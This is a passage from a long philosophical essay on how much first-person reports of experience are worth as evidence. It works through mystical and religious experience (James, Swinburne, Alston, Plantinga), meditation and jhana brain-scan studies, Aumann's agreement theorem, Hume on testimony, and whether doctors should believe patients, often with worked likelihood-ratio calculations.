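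Dennett's objection to first-person investigation is harder to answer. According to *Phenomenological Skepticism Reconsidered*, Dennett thinks a science needs a community whose members rely on shared observations, while people who study their own experience rely on private access and so make statements that nobody can refute. Tart could reply that his trained observers would be such a community. But he wrote that nobody could yet say what adequate training would be, and that very few people might complete it. He says that if someone sets up similar conditions and doesn't have the same experience, this proves that the original investigator described the conditions and observations wrongly, or missed something essential about the conditions. But until there is a standard of training, the original investigator can always answer that the other person wasn't properly trained.

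One of Tart's experiments had a better check. In 1968 a young woman who often felt that she left her body spent four nights in his laboratory, and he asked her to read a five-digit number on a shelf above the bed. She got it right. A single guess would be right one time in 100,000. Anyone could compare her answer with the number, whatever state she had been in. But Tart acknowledged that she might have seen the number reflected in the case of a wall clock. If there was at least a 1% chance that she had seen it in some ordinary way, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 100. Another laboratory could remove the clock and try again with new numbers.

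The Parapsychological Association's *New Thinking Allowed* (2018) described state-specific sciences as an ambition that Tart had yet to realise. A milder version of his idea survives among scientists who study psychedelics. *Psychedelic researchers' own experiences of psychedelic substances* cites the argument that nobody can know the nature of an experience without having had it. Taking the drug may well help a researcher ask better questions, but it doesn't make her a better judge of whether what she felt was true.

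### William James on the authority of mystical states

Seventy years before Tart's article, the psychologist and philosopher William James asked what mystical experience entitles anyone to believe. *William James on Mystical Experience* (Sanderson, 2024) describes some Christians who report sensing the presence of Jesus, some Hindus who report feeling at one with Brahman, which they regard as the permanent core of reality, and some people with no religion who report losing themselves in the vastness of the universe. James thought such states had two main features: people can't adequately describe them to someone who hasn't had them, and the states seem to be ones of knowledge as well as feeling.

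James (1902), in *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, reaches three conclusions:

- Well-developed mystical states usually have absolute authority over the people who have them, and have a right to it.
- Nobody else has a duty to accept what they seem to reveal.
- Their existence shows that ordinary reasoning from the senses is only one kind of consciousness, and leaves open the possibility of other kinds of truth.

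His argument for the mystic's right makes three points, but only the last bears on whether the mystic is correct. The first is the psychological point that we can put a mystic in prison or a madhouse without changing his mind. The second is an appeal to tolerance, in which he asks what right the majority has to tell a man how to live if he has found a truth he can live by. Finally, he argues that everyone's ordinary beliefs rest on direct perception through the senses, and that mystical experience is just as direct for those who have it.

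James considers whether people who are not mystics should be persuaded by the argument that so many mystics could hardly all be wrong. He replies that an appeal to numbers has no logical force. That is too strong, because agreement is good evidence when the people who agree could have gone wrong independently. His better reply is that mystics agree much less than they seem to. Religious schools have selected and preserved the experiences that fit their traditions, and even these experiences differ. The Vedanta philosophers of India found that everything is one, the Sankhya philosophers found two basic principles, and the great Spanish mystics felt united with a God who remained a separate person.

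James adds that textbooks on insanity are full of similar experiences. People with paranoia also find immense importance in tiny events, hear voices and receive missions, but the meanings they find are dreadful. He thinks both kinds of experience come from the same region of the mind, so this origin doesn't guarantee truth. Whatever comes from that region "must be sifted and tested", as we test what comes from the senses.

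The word "absolute" in James's first conclusion is hard to accept, because a man with paranoia perceives the plot against him as directly as a mystic perceives God. If directness gave an experience absolute authority, he would be entitled to his delusion. A mystic who reads James's chapter also learns about the delusions and the disagreements, like any other reader. The vividness of her own experience hardly entitles her to ignore them, since the other people's experiences were vivid too.

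A weaker version of both conclusions can stand, but it justifies only a difference in degree between the mystic's confidence and other people's. She has had the experience, while others have only her description, which by James's account leaves a lot out. Similarly, someone with no ear for music may be right to doubt a symphony's greatness when his friend is right to be sure of it. How far the experience supports the mystic's belief depends on how often people have such experiences when the belief is false, and she can't learn that from the experience. If this rarely happens, an outsider who trusts her description should also take it seriously, and if it often happens, she should be doubtful too.

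If James meant only that nobody may force the mystic to change her mind, his conclusions are easy to reconcile, because a person can have the right to hold a belief that her evidence doesn't support.

### Swinburne and Alston on perceiving God

James concluded that people are permitted to believe their religious experiences. Two later philosophers, Richard Swinburne and William Alston, argued for a stronger conclusion, and both started from the trust that people place in their senses.

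In *The Existence of God* (1979), Swinburne defends what he calls the principle of credulity. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If it seems to someone that a thing is present, then it probably is present, unless there is a special reason for doubt.
2. It has seemed to many people that God was present to them.
3. In most of these cases there is no special reason for doubt.
4. So God was probably present to them.

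He supports the opening premise by arguing that a person has to start by trusting something. A woman who refused to trust her eyes until she had checked how accurate they had been would have to rely on her memory, which is only another way that things seem to her.

Swinburne recognises four special reasons to doubt a report of an experience. The person or the conditions may be unreliable, for example if she has taken LSD. Similar claims may have proved false. There may be strong evidence that what she reports perceiving wasn't there, or that something else caused the experience. He thinks most people who report experiences of God are not drugged or otherwise unreliable, and that a critic who says God wasn't there must show that God very probably doesn't exist.

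Alston's *Perceiving God* (1991) is about ways of forming beliefs and not about single experiences:

1. Nobody can show that sense perception is reliable without relying on it.
2. It is still reasonable to rely on it, because it is a firmly established social practice and there is no good reason to think it unreliable.
3. The same should hold for any other practice that is firmly established and that we have no good reason to think unreliable.
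4. Christians have an established practice of forming beliefs about God from what they take to be experiences of him.
5. There is no good reason to think that this practice is unreliable.
6. So it is reasonable for Christians to rely on it.

Alston doesn't think Christians should accept everything that seems to come from God. A nun who believes that God has told her to stop feeding the poor can check the message against scripture and her church's teaching, and can consider how it affects the way she lives. These checks give Christians a way to reject mistakes from within their own practice.

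Goldman's argument about introspection had much the same structure, and the same reply applies here. Eyesight passes tests that it could have failed. Someone who misjudges a step will fall, whatever their community believes about the step, but it is much less clear what would happen to a Christian who misperceived God.

### Conflicting experiences, natural causes and missing checks

James quotes two people whose revelations under anaesthetics contradict each other about whether the universe has a purpose. Benjamin Paul Blood, who had such revelations for 27 years, came to believe that all is safe, and that eternity has no final purpose and no scheme. A woman who had ether for an operation saw a great being travel across the sky on a streak of lightning made of human spirits. He used her pain to bend the lightning and change his course, and she believed that every distress in her life had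 contributed to this one piece of work.

Swinburne answers such conflicts by saying that people describe their experiences in the words of their own culture, and can make a less detailed claim if the details conflict. Blood and the woman might both say they had met something greater than themselves. That claim keeps part of what each reported, but leaves out the part that would support one religion over another. James had already concluded that the mystical feeling has no definite doctrine of its own and can combine with almost any.

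Alston takes the conflicts more seriously, and admits they make Christian belief less well justified than it would be without them. But he thinks a Christian may stay with the practice she knows, because there is no neutral way to decide which practice is best. He asks us to imagine cultures whose members saw the world as a continuous fluid instead of separate objects, and got along just as well as we do. Even if we couldn't prove them wrong, he says, it would be reasonable for us to go on seeing objects.

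If we actually met such people, though, we ought to become less sure that objects are a basic part of the world. Suppose ten religions of equal standing gave incompatible answers to the same question, each based on its members' experiences. At most one could be right, so a believer with no other reason to favour her own religion should think its answer at most 10% likely to be right. It might still be sensible for her to go on living by that religion.

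The woman who had a vision under ether knew how a doctor would explain it. By her own account, she was given too little ether for a slight operation, in a bed pushed up against a window. Swinburne and Alston would both reply that God might work through ether as he works through everything else, and they are right that a natural cause doesn't rule him out. But if ether produces visions of this kind equally often whether or not there is a great being in the sky, then her vision has a likelihood ratio of 1, and she would need some other reason to believe in the being, even if the belief is true.

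Some critics object that religious experience lacks the checks that people use when they disagree about what they see. If I say there is a cat in the garden, you can go and look, and if you see no cat, one of us is probably wrong. Alston replies that it is unfair to demand such a check for experiences of God, who isn't a physical object and may choose whom to appear to. William Rowe turned this reply into an objection to Swinburne, arguing that if God appears when he likes, nobody knows in what conditions an honest person would fail to perceive him, so nobody knows how to recognise a deluded one. We can safely apply Swinburne's principle of credulity to reports of cats because we know a good deal about how people come to see cats that aren't there.

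Michael Martin, another critic, pointed out that God seems absent to some people. Swinburne answers that an experience of absence counts as evidence only if the person would have perceived the thing had it been there. This is correct, and it explains why a quick glance doesn't show that a house has no mice. But this condition means that an experience of God's presence can count in favour of his existence while hardly any experience can count against it.

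### Tests that cannot fail

The promise in the Book of Mormon specifies when an answer should come, so the test should be able to fail. Suppose that 30% of people who say this prayer would feel warmth or peace even if the book were false, because they hope for it. If the book is true, everyone who is sincere will feel it, and so will 30% of those who aren't. A woman thinks the book is 50% likely to be true, and she is 90% sure that she is sincere.

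She prays and feels nothing. The probability of this is 70% if the book is false. If the book is true, this can happen only if she is insincere, so the probability is 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.1, and her confidence in the book should fall from 50% to about 9%. Her suspicion that she wasn't sincere should rise only from 10% to about 18%. If she had felt the warmth, the ratio would have been 0.93/0.3, or 3.1, and her confidence in the book would have risen to about 76%.

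A missionary might tell her that she can't have been sincere, so her feeling nothing doesn't count against the book. That would be right only if feeling nothing were 70% likely whether the book was true or false. But feeling warmth would then be 30% likely in either case, which also gives a likelihood ratio of 1, so he couldn't present the people who felt it as evidence for the book.

He might try to avoid this by looking at large numbers of people. If 40% of those who pray report an answer, he can conclude that one person in seven was sincere, since 1/7 + (6/7 × 0.3) = 0.4. If 90% report one, he can conclude that six in seven were. If he infers sincerity from the reports in this way, his theory fits any figure from 30% upwards, so no such figure can support it.

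It is also easy to make a test that hardly anyone fails. Suppose a man has a 5% chance of feeling something on any night even if nobody is there to answer him, and a friend tells him to keep asking until he gets an answer. By the sixtieth night, he has about a 95% chance of having felt something, so the fact that he eventually did has, on its own, a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.05. The length of his wait might be stronger evidence, but people who describe answered prayers don't usually mention the earlier nights when nothing happened.

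The reply "You haven't practised enough" works in a similar way. Pupils who notice nothing tend to give up, so after ten years nearly everyone still practising can confirm what the teacher promised. Those who quit, even after nine years, can always wonder whether they stopped too soon.

### The microscope also takes training

A meditation teacher can fairly reply that beginners in science also fail to see what they are told to look for. A student using a microscope for the first time may see only a blur and her own eyelashes. Her tutor tells her to keep practising, and nobody concludes that biologists' claims about cells are untestable. Tart was right that most scientific observations need training, so blaming a failure on the observer can't be wrong in itself.

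The tutor, by contrast, can test the student's competence without asking whether she sees the structure he described. He can ask her to count lines ruled a hundredth of a millimetre apart on a glass slide, or to tell unlabelled samples of onion skin and human cheek apart. If she passes these tests and still can't find the structure, he has to take her failure seriously.

Some meditation skills can be measured. In *A mind you can count on* (2014), Levinson and colleagues asked people to count their breaths from one to nine repeatedly, pressing one button for the first eight breaths and another for the ninth. A computer compared the presses with their breathing. A teacher could use such a test to say in advance who was ready to reach a certain state. If he predicted that most people who could keep count for half an hour would reach it within a month, and only five in a hundred did, his prediction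 would be wrong, and lack of effort alone would not explain why.

Sincerity is harder to measure from outside, but the person who prays may be able to judge it well. A missionary who has met the woman twice might reasonably wonder whether she meant her prayer, while she remembers that she wanted the book to be true and had arranged to be baptised. If these memories make her 99% sure that she was sincere instead of 90%, feeling nothing becomes ten times as strong as evidence against the book, with a likelihood ratio of 0.01. First-person evidence against a religious claim can therefore be strong for someone who can't prove to anyone else that she prayed sincerely.

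Training can also teach people to see what isn't there. Around 1900 the astronomer Percival Lowell drew hundreds of canals on Mars, and other practised observers drew them too. Spacecraft photographs later showed none. The observers had seen one another's maps and were looking for faint lines at the limit of what the eye can detect. A pupil who reads a detailed description of a blissful state and then meditates for a thousand hours waiting for it is in a similar position. She may learn to notice something that was there all along, to bring about a new experience, or only to use the right words.

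An experimenter could try to separate these possibilities by teaching two groups the same technique, but telling one that bliss comes before calm, as the Buddhist texts say, and the other that calm comes first. If both groups reported bliss first, the technique itself would seem to produce that order. If each group reported the order it had been told, its members would have been following a suggestion. Neither result would show that the experience was fake, because a suggestion can change what people feel as well as what they say.

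### What studies of advanced meditators support

The blissful states in those texts are the *jhanas*, eight stages of absorption that meditators enter one after another. The early ones are joyful, and in the later ones people report little sense of their surroundings and hardly any thoughts. Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025), in *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, scanned the brains of 20 people who could reach these states and had practised for an average of 17 years and about 20,500 hours.

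The meditators lay in the scanner with their eyes closed and pressed a button each time they moved from one jhana to the next. A complete run took about 34 minutes. Afterwards they rated each jhana from 1 to 10 on how steady and how wide their attention had been, and on how well the experience matched that jhana's definition. They also rated the sights, sounds and thoughts they had noticed. For comparison, they spent eight minutes recalling the past week and another eight counting down from 10,000 in fives. The researchers chose these tasks instead of rest because such experienced people might have started to meditate while resting.

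The scans during jhana differed clearly from those during the two tasks. The researchers measured how closely the activity of neighbouring points in the brain rose and fell together. During jhana, this local synchrony was lower in areas at the front of the brain used for planning and for telling oneself stories, and higher in areas at the back that handle sight and other senses. The pattern also correlated with the ratings at 0.80. Chance is unlikely to explain this, but the figure is probably too high, because the researchers searched 498 brain regions for the combination that best fitted the ratings. Testing the pattern on a new group of meditators would give a fairer estimate.

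Treves, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation*, scanned one meditator during 27 runs and found three patterns of brain activity that distinguished jhana from ordinary thinking. Other studies link meditators' reports more closely to measurements. *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices*, a review of 35 meditation studies, describes work in which researchers tracked activity in a region towards the back of the brain as people meditated. Activity there fell during effortless, undistracted awareness and rose when people tried to control their minds. Ehmann, Sezer and colleagues (2025), in *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators*, found preliminary evidence that long-term meditators are more aware of their bodies and find pain less distressing.

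Together these results are good evidence that the meditators enter a distinctive state and are not just describing sitting still in elaborate terms. They can enter this state more or less at will, and others can record differences between it and counting or remembering.

The scan evidence gives weaker support to the claim that there are eight distinct states in the traditional order. Everyone went through the jhanas in the same sequence, so some of the gradual change might come from spending half an hour in a noisy scanner. The participants belonged to established meditation communities and knew the definitions they were rating themselves against. A stricter test would ask researchers to sort the scans by jhana without being told which was which, much as Wood asked his hosts to say where his hand was.

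The study also can't show how likely a beginner is to succeed, because Yang and colleagues recruited people who could already enter the states, as their purposes required. To test the practice claim, someone would have to follow everyone who took up the practice, including those who gave up.

Some meditators make a rarer claim that is even harder to check. They say they can switch off experience altogether for a chosen time, a state that resembles what some Buddhist traditions regard as the highest attainment. In *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation*, Yang, Kadambi and colleagues (2026) scanned three men who each tried to enter this state in three sessions of about 15 minutes. The men pressed a button as they began to enter the state and again when they came out, and the researchers discarded the first and last minute between the presses. Local synchrony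 increased in some sensory areas and fell in other parts of the brain. The researchers conclude that consciousness can cease without a general shutdown of the brain.

The men couldn't report an absence of experience while it lasted, because reporting it would have been an experience. They said afterwards that there had been nothing, and two of them gave their accounts only after the data collection had ended. They would have been about as likely to say this if they had had experiences but formed no memory of them, just as someone who wakes with no memory of a dream may still have dreamed. The researchers defined the state as one without *reportable* experience, which fits both explanations, but their conclusion about consciousness holds only if experience stopped.

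Neither team claims to have confirmed a religious doctrine. In their study of the jhanas, Yang and colleagues gave the states a technical name partly to separate the science from centuries of argument over how to define them. Psychedelic researchers disagree about how far to take this separation. Sanders and Zijlmans wanted their field to drop the idea of mystical experience because of its links with the supernatural. Jylkkä (2021), in *Reconciling Mystical Experiences with Naturalistic Psychedelic Science*, replied that these experiences feel real to the people who have them, and that whether they are true is a question for philosophy. *Psychedelic-induced mystical experiences* likewise defends studying the experiences separately from judging the metaphysical claims people base on them.

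This separation seems right for claims about the rest of the universe. In the fifth jhana, as traditionally described, meditators experience boundless space. A scan can help show that they are having an unusual experience, but it would look the same whether or not space is infinite, so astronomers would still need to measure space to investigate that question.

Claims about the mind are different, because the state is an example of what a mind can do. If people in a late jhana are awake and aware with no stream of words in their heads, then awareness doesn't require inner speech. The evidence for this depends on the quality of their reports, but it doesn't require anyone to accept Buddhism. The Buddhist teaching that there is no lasting self requires a larger inference. A meditator may stop noticing a self for an hour. This would probably happen if there were no self to notice, but it could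 also happen if there were one and she had stopped paying attention to it, as people stop hearing a clock that is still ticking.

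## What a report should mean to someone who did not have the experience

William James thought that a mystic's experience doesn't oblige anyone else to believe what it seemed to reveal. But other people may still have some reason to believe a report, and how much depends on what, other than its being true, could have led someone to make it. People disagree about this for religious experiences, so a theft is an easier case to start with.

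### The stolen letter

In *The Foundations of Theism*, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga (1986) imagines that he has applied for a fellowship and written to a colleague offering a bribe for a recommendation. The colleague gives the letter to the head of department, and it then vanishes from the head's office. Plantinga had a motive and an opportunity to steal it, and he has done such things before. A very reliable member of the department also reports seeing him slip into the office around the time it vanished. His colleagues, who are fair-minded and had been well disposed towards him, conclude that he took the letter. But he clearly remembers spending the whole afternoon alone in the woods. He thinks it obvious that he can reasonably go on believing he was there, although he knows everything his colleagues know.

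Plantinga gives no numbers, but invented ones show how both sides could be reasoning well. Suppose the shared evidence makes the odds 20 to 1 that he is guilty. If he is innocent, there is a 95% chance that he would remember the walk, and if he is guilty, a 1% chance. His own odds of guilt are then

20 × 0.01/0.95 ≈ 0.21

which is a probability of about 17%. His colleagues have his denial instead of his memory. Suppose an innocent man would deny the theft 98% of the time and a thief 90% of the time. Their odds are

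20 × 0.9/0.98 ≈ 18

or a probability of about 95%.

The man's memory of his walk favours his innocence by 95 to 1, but his denial favours it by only about 1.1 to 1. The denial is much weaker evidence because most thieves would say the same thing without remembering any walk. If only 20% of thieves would deny the theft, his denial would lower his colleagues' confidence in his guilt to about 80%. But he has just tried to bribe a referee, so he can hardly expect them to think him that honest. He would do better to mention something they could check, such as a forester he saw felling an oak at three o'clock.

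The weakest point in his reasoning is the 1%, which assumes that his memory is sound. If a thief in his position had a 5% chance of remembering such a walk, his probability of guilt would be 51%, and at 20% it would be 81%. He can't tell which figure is right from how clear the memory seems, because a false memory can seem clear too. In 1995 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people a false story about getting lost in a shopping centre as children, and about a quarter came to remember it, at least in part.

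It is harder to imagine someone forgetting a theft he committed yesterday and remembering a walk instead. If his colleagues accuse him the next morning, the figure of 1% may even be too high. If they accuse him a year later, and he walks in the woods most afternoons, he could easily be remembering a real walk from a different day.

Plantinga's story also makes the memory look more reliable than it is, because Plantinga tells the reader that the man is innocent. The man himself has only his memory to go on. A thief who falsely remembered the same thing would find it just as obvious that he was innocent, and would be just as reasonable in believing it.

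Plantinga uses the example to support belief in God. He says that Moses, when he heard God speak from the burning bush, had stronger grounds for his belief than any passing Freudian could have offered against it. Rowe's objection to Swinburne applies here too, because we know much more about how people misremember an afternoon than about how they come to hear such voices.

### Aumann's theorem on agreement

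It may seem odd that reasonable people could talk this over and remain at 17% and 95%. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that in some conditions they cannot. His theorem makes three main assumptions:

- Two people start with the same prior probabilities.
- Each has updated them correctly on what he or she has learned.
- Their resulting probabilities for some claim are *common knowledge*. Each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

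If all three hold, the two probabilities must be equal.

The proof starts with all the situations that the common knowledge of the two people, Ann and Bob, leaves open. Ann's private information divides these situations into groups, and her probability for the claim is the same number in every group, so the claim's average probability over all the groups is that number too. Bob's information divides the same situations differently, but by the same argument the average also equals his number. Because they started with the same priors, there is only one average, so Ann and Bob agree.

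Aumann illustrates the result with a coin of unknown bias, where every degree of bias is equally likely at first. Ann tosses it once in private, gets heads, and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Bob tosses it once in private, gets tails, and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each had made several tosses without knowing how many the other had made, they might have to exchange figures more than once, but they would still agree in the end.

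Ann never has to tell Bob how her coin landed. Econlib quotes Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who call a person's opinion a powerful summary of everything that person knows. Scott Aaronson adds in *The Complexity of Agreement* that the result holds even if neither person knows what sort of evidence the other has. So Plantinga's inability to share his memory is not enough to explain the disagreement, since he only has to share his probability for the claim.

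Aumann says that two people's probabilities become common knowledge if they tell each other and *trust* each other. Plantinga's colleagues can hear him put the probability of his guilt at 17%, but a thief would say that too, so his probability doesn't become common knowledge. If they were certain that he was sincere, they could infer that he had the memory, and if they also accepted his 1%, they would arrive at 17% themselves.

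Partial trust helps somewhat. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) prove in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* that two people's probabilities can't be far apart when they are close to being common knowledge. Their results also cover noisy communication. But they give Plantinga little help, because his colleagues are far from knowing what he really thinks.

The two sides may also start from different priors. He may believe that his memory is excellent, while they suspect that people who do shameful things often forget them. They would then disagree even if they trusted his word completely. Aumann noticed that people who respect each other often disagree heartily about probabilities. He thought this might count against the idea that everyone should start from the same priors, but that it might also be because each suspects the other of biased reasoning.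 In some thought experiments from quantum physics, people are said to disagree even when they trust each other completely and start from the same priors.

### Insight that nobody can pass on

Unlike the man accused of theft, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen could not say what his private evidence was. He believed that free will is incompatible with determinism. David Lewis, whom he considered a formidable philosopher, disagreed, though he knew and understood every argument van Inwagen could offer. In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, van Inwagen asks how he can still be justified in his view. His best guess is that he has some philosophical insight that Lewis lacks and that he can't communicate. He admits this guess may be wrong, and is confident only that the question has *some* good answer.

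Lewis could say the same about himself. Suppose a philosopher feels that he has such an insight 90% of the time when he is right and 30% of the time when he is wrong. Van Inwagen's feeling favours his view by 3 to 1. But if Lewis feels the same way, his feeling favours the opposite view by 3 to 1, and the odds are unchanged. Overcoming Bias' *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis* points out that van Inwagen is most sure of the very claim in dispute, that he must somehow be justified in disagreeing with someone smarter who has understood the same arguments.

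The witness in the department could also appeal to a private memory, that of seeing Plantinga at the office door. But there is reason to trust his memory more than hers. She glimpsed someone entering a room and could have mistaken another man for him, whereas he would have to be wrong about a whole afternoon of his own life. Van Inwagen offers no comparable reason to trust his insight more than Lewis's. A record of his hunches proving right in earlier disputes would be one, but philosophers rarely have such a record because they seldom settle their disputes.

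In a nineteenth-century lecture, the mathematician W. K. Clifford said that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, and people have quoted this against religion ever since. Van Inwagen replies that these critics face a dilemma. If only public evidence counts, most political and philosophical beliefs also fail Clifford's test, since equally well-informed people reject them. If private insight also counts, nobody can be sure that religious believers don't have some.

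Van Inwagen seems right that critics of religion should apply the same standard to everything. But they could do so by becoming less confident about politics and philosophy too. He says he doesn't want to be unable to accept any philosophical thesis of consequence. This wish explains why he resists that conclusion, but it isn't evidence that he has an insight.

### Hume on testimony

In his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume says that we trust testimony because we have found that it usually matches the facts. When a witness reports something very unlikely, he argues, we should compare how improbable the event is with how improbable it is that the testimony is false. We should accept a miracle on testimony only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

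Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance of having happened, and a witness would report it 99% of the time if it had and 1% of the time if it hadn't. Her report multiplies the odds by 99, but that raises the probability only to about one in 10,000. Hume's rule can lead a careful person to reject the truth. Hume mentions an Indian prince who had never known a cold climate and refused to believe the first reports of frost. He thought the prince reasoned correctly.

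Richard Price, a minister who also worked on probability, objected in the 1760s that we believe unlikely reports all the time. When a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery with 10,000 tickets, readers believe it, though that number had only a one in 10,000 chance of winning. Hume's defenders can answer that a mistaken newspaper would be unlikely to print that particular number. If the paper is wrong 1% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other tickets, then in a million draws it would print this number wrongly about once and correctly about 99 times, so readers can be 99% sure of the report.

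A man who holds ticket 4,721 and announces that he has won gives weaker evidence than the newspaper, even though they are equally honest and report the same number. His errors would all favor the claim that his own ticket won. If he would lie about it 1% of the time, his report multiplies the odds that he won by only 100, which leaves the probability at about 1%.

### When many reports add up

Earlier calculations about N-rays showed that agreement is weak evidence when the people who agree share a source of error. When they don't, even a few reports of private experiences can be strong evidence. In Astral Codex Ten's *Can People Be Honestly Wrong About Their Own Experiences?*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines that everyone who takes a certain drug says that time has slowed down, including people who didn't know about this reputation. They could hardly all have invented the same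 lie. If ten of them each independently invented one of 20 equally likely effects, the chance that all ten would choose the same one is about 1 in 500 billion.

Matching details make reports more credible only if the speakers didn't get them from the same place. During the pandemic, neurologists saw a sharp rise in teenage girls with tics, and many of those at one Chicago clinic kept blurting out the word "beans". That is far too specific to be a coincidence, so their agreement was excellent evidence of a common cause. The cause turned out to be TikTok videos by a British performer with more than 15 million followers, whom the girls had been watching. This didn't show that they were faking, because a person might pick up a tic from a video and be unable to stop it.

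A report also counts for more when the speaker could lose something by making it. A lorry driver who tells her doctor that she has blackouts may lose her licence, so few drivers would invent them. Someone who describes blackouts to an admiring audience has more to gain. Alexander says that one of his acquaintances admitted to having several personalities only when the subject happened to come up, and he takes this as evidence against the theory that people say such things for attention.

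Reported successes can pile up because nobody counts the failures. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Jhanas* reports that when Alexander wrote about jhana, a blissful meditative state, 21 commenters said they had experienced it and seven said they were pretty sure it wasn't real as described. Suppose 50,000 people read the post and one in 2,000 would claim any impressive experience that came up. That would produce 25 claims even if nobody had reached jhana. The details of the claims are more useful than the total, because several commenters said they had reached the state and found it merely nice or had got bored with it, which boasters would be less likely to say.

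### Lying, honest error and real differences between minds

Alexander concluded that jhana is probably real. He argued that we believe people who say they have migraines, although the evidence is mostly their own word. Speaking to the dead would break the known laws of physics, but feeling intense pleasure would not, and the drug MDMA shows that brains can produce it. Jhana is therefore much less improbable than speaking to the dead, so by Hume's comparison weaker testimony can support it.

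Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Resident Contrarian On Unfalsifiable Internal States* quotes a reply from the blogger Resident Contrarian, who was not persuaded. He pointed to people on TikTok who say they contain many quirky personalities, and to "spoonies", an online community of people with illnesses that doctors can't diagnose. He thought most of them were not genuine, so he concluded that thousands of people reporting an experience proves little. He also thought people with ordinary social skills can often tell when someone is lying, even if they can't explain how, just as a child can catch a ball without knowing any physics.

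Alexander answered that Resident Contrarian was asking others to take his unusual mental ability on trust. One reader objected that spotting lies is a normal skill, which people can verify. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed studies of this skill with more than 24,000 participants and found that people could tell lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A hunch that a stranger is lying therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. People may do better with friends, or when more is at stake than in a laboratory.

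Alexander's stronger argument is about how much minds differ. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton found that people who couldn't picture things in their heads thought everyone else was speaking figuratively, and didn't believe him when he told them otherwise. Some people with synaesthesia see each numeral in its own colour, and scientists once suspected them of being crazy or wanting attention. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran then found that they could pick out 2s among 5s faster than other people, an advantage they wouldn't have had if they were only pretending to see colours.

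These cases show that disbelief is a poor guide when it rests on never having had the experience. Someone who can't form mental pictures will find the idea strange whether or not other people can form them, so the strangeness has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Alexander makes the stronger claim that people who doubt strange experiences have been wrong so often that we should start out inclined to believe the next report. But his examples are mostly ones that support this claim, and he would need to weigh them against cases where the doubters were right, such as N-rays.

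A sincere report can also be false. Sam Harris describes a woman who told a Tibetan teacher that she had gone a week without thoughts. He asked her to sit and tell him when the next one came. Within about half a minute, she realised that she had been thinking all along, mostly about how free of thought she was. She had probably been sincere, since a liar could have kept up the pretence.

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers a way to save the idea that people can't be wrong about their own experience. Someone who says he isn't hungry and then wolfs down a meal may be right that he *felt* no hunger, even though his body needed food. Alexander admits that this is nearly a tautology, since it turns any mistaken report into a correct report of something else. It also makes the report less informative to a listener. If a woman says she had no thoughts, and her words mean only that it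 seemed that way to her, they can be true and tell us little about whether she had any.

Another reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that people may follow a "script" they already know, so a meditator who has read that jhana is ten times better than sex may feel more bliss and also exaggerate it.

Resident Contrarian wanted room to remain unconvinced without calling anyone a liar. Alexander replied that the middle ground runs from 1% to 99%, so it isn't enough to say that one is somewhere in the middle. Both points seem fair, and the disagreement gets smaller if we separate sincerity from accuracy. An outsider can be 95% sure that someone is sincere but only 50% sure that she has described her experience correctly. Alexander doubts a man's report of seeing seven-dimensional objects on the drug DMT. He suspects that the man saw something like wavy lines and felt certain that they had seven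 dimensions.

### Patients' testimony

Whether to believe a report matters more in medicine than on a blog, because a patient whose doctor doesn't believe her may go untreated. Astral Codex Ten describes a patient with odd symptoms that the usual tests didn't explain. One doctor after another accused the patient of making them up. After a year or two of misery, another doctor investigated further and found a tumour the size of a tennis ball. The symptoms went away when surgeons removed it.

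The philosophers Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd argued in 2014 that disbelieving a patient's report can be an injustice as well as a mistake. They drew on Miranda Fricker, who calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word too little weight. Carel and Kidd say that ill people are especially vulnerable to this, because others tend to assume that illness makes them confused or too emotional to be reliable. Patients may also lack words for what they feel, or find that doctors recognise only the parts that fit medical categories. Doctors then lose information they can't get elsewhere, and patients learn to stop offering it.

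An honest patient can also look dishonest because of the questions she has to answer. Alexander defends a woman who was criticized for giving advice on TikTok about how to "lie" to a doctor. Her advice was for people who avoid fainting by eating salt, wearing compression socks and squeezing their thighs before they stand up. She told them to say that they faint. If a form asks whether they faint, "no" would be literally true but would mislead the doctor more than "yes".

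Alexander guesses that 20% of spoonies have a known illness that doctors have missed, 30% have an illness that medicine doesn't yet understand, 45% have symptoms with a psychological cause, and 5% are faking. He says he made these numbers up, but if they are even roughly right, a doctor who treats all spoonies as fakers is unfair to about 19 out of 20 of them. That includes the 45%, because pain with a psychological cause hurts as much as any other pain.

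A doctor doesn't have to think an illness is likely before testing for it. If missing a tumour is 50 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan, the scan is worthwhile whenever the chance of a tumour is above about 2%. But tests can also do harm. If one patient in 1,000 has a tumour and the scan gives a false alarm for 5% of the others, it will frighten about 50 healthy people for every tumour it finds. So a doctor can believe a patient's account of her symptoms without ordering every test she asks for.

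Giving someone's word less weight also isn't always prejudice. A doctor can reasonably doubt a patient's account of what caused her symptoms, because patients of every sort are bad at judging that. Discounting a report because the patient is young, female or anxious, without evidence that such patients' reports are less reliable, is prejudice. The argument from injustice is therefore strongest for experience claims and much weaker for cause claims. After the SAMSON trial, for example, a doctor could believe that a participant's legs ached and still tell her that the statin probably didn't cause the aching.

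## Claims whose evidence could reach only one observer

The dying man who expected his experiences to continue after death could not have told anyone still alive if he was right, whereas a patient whose legs ache can tell her doctor.

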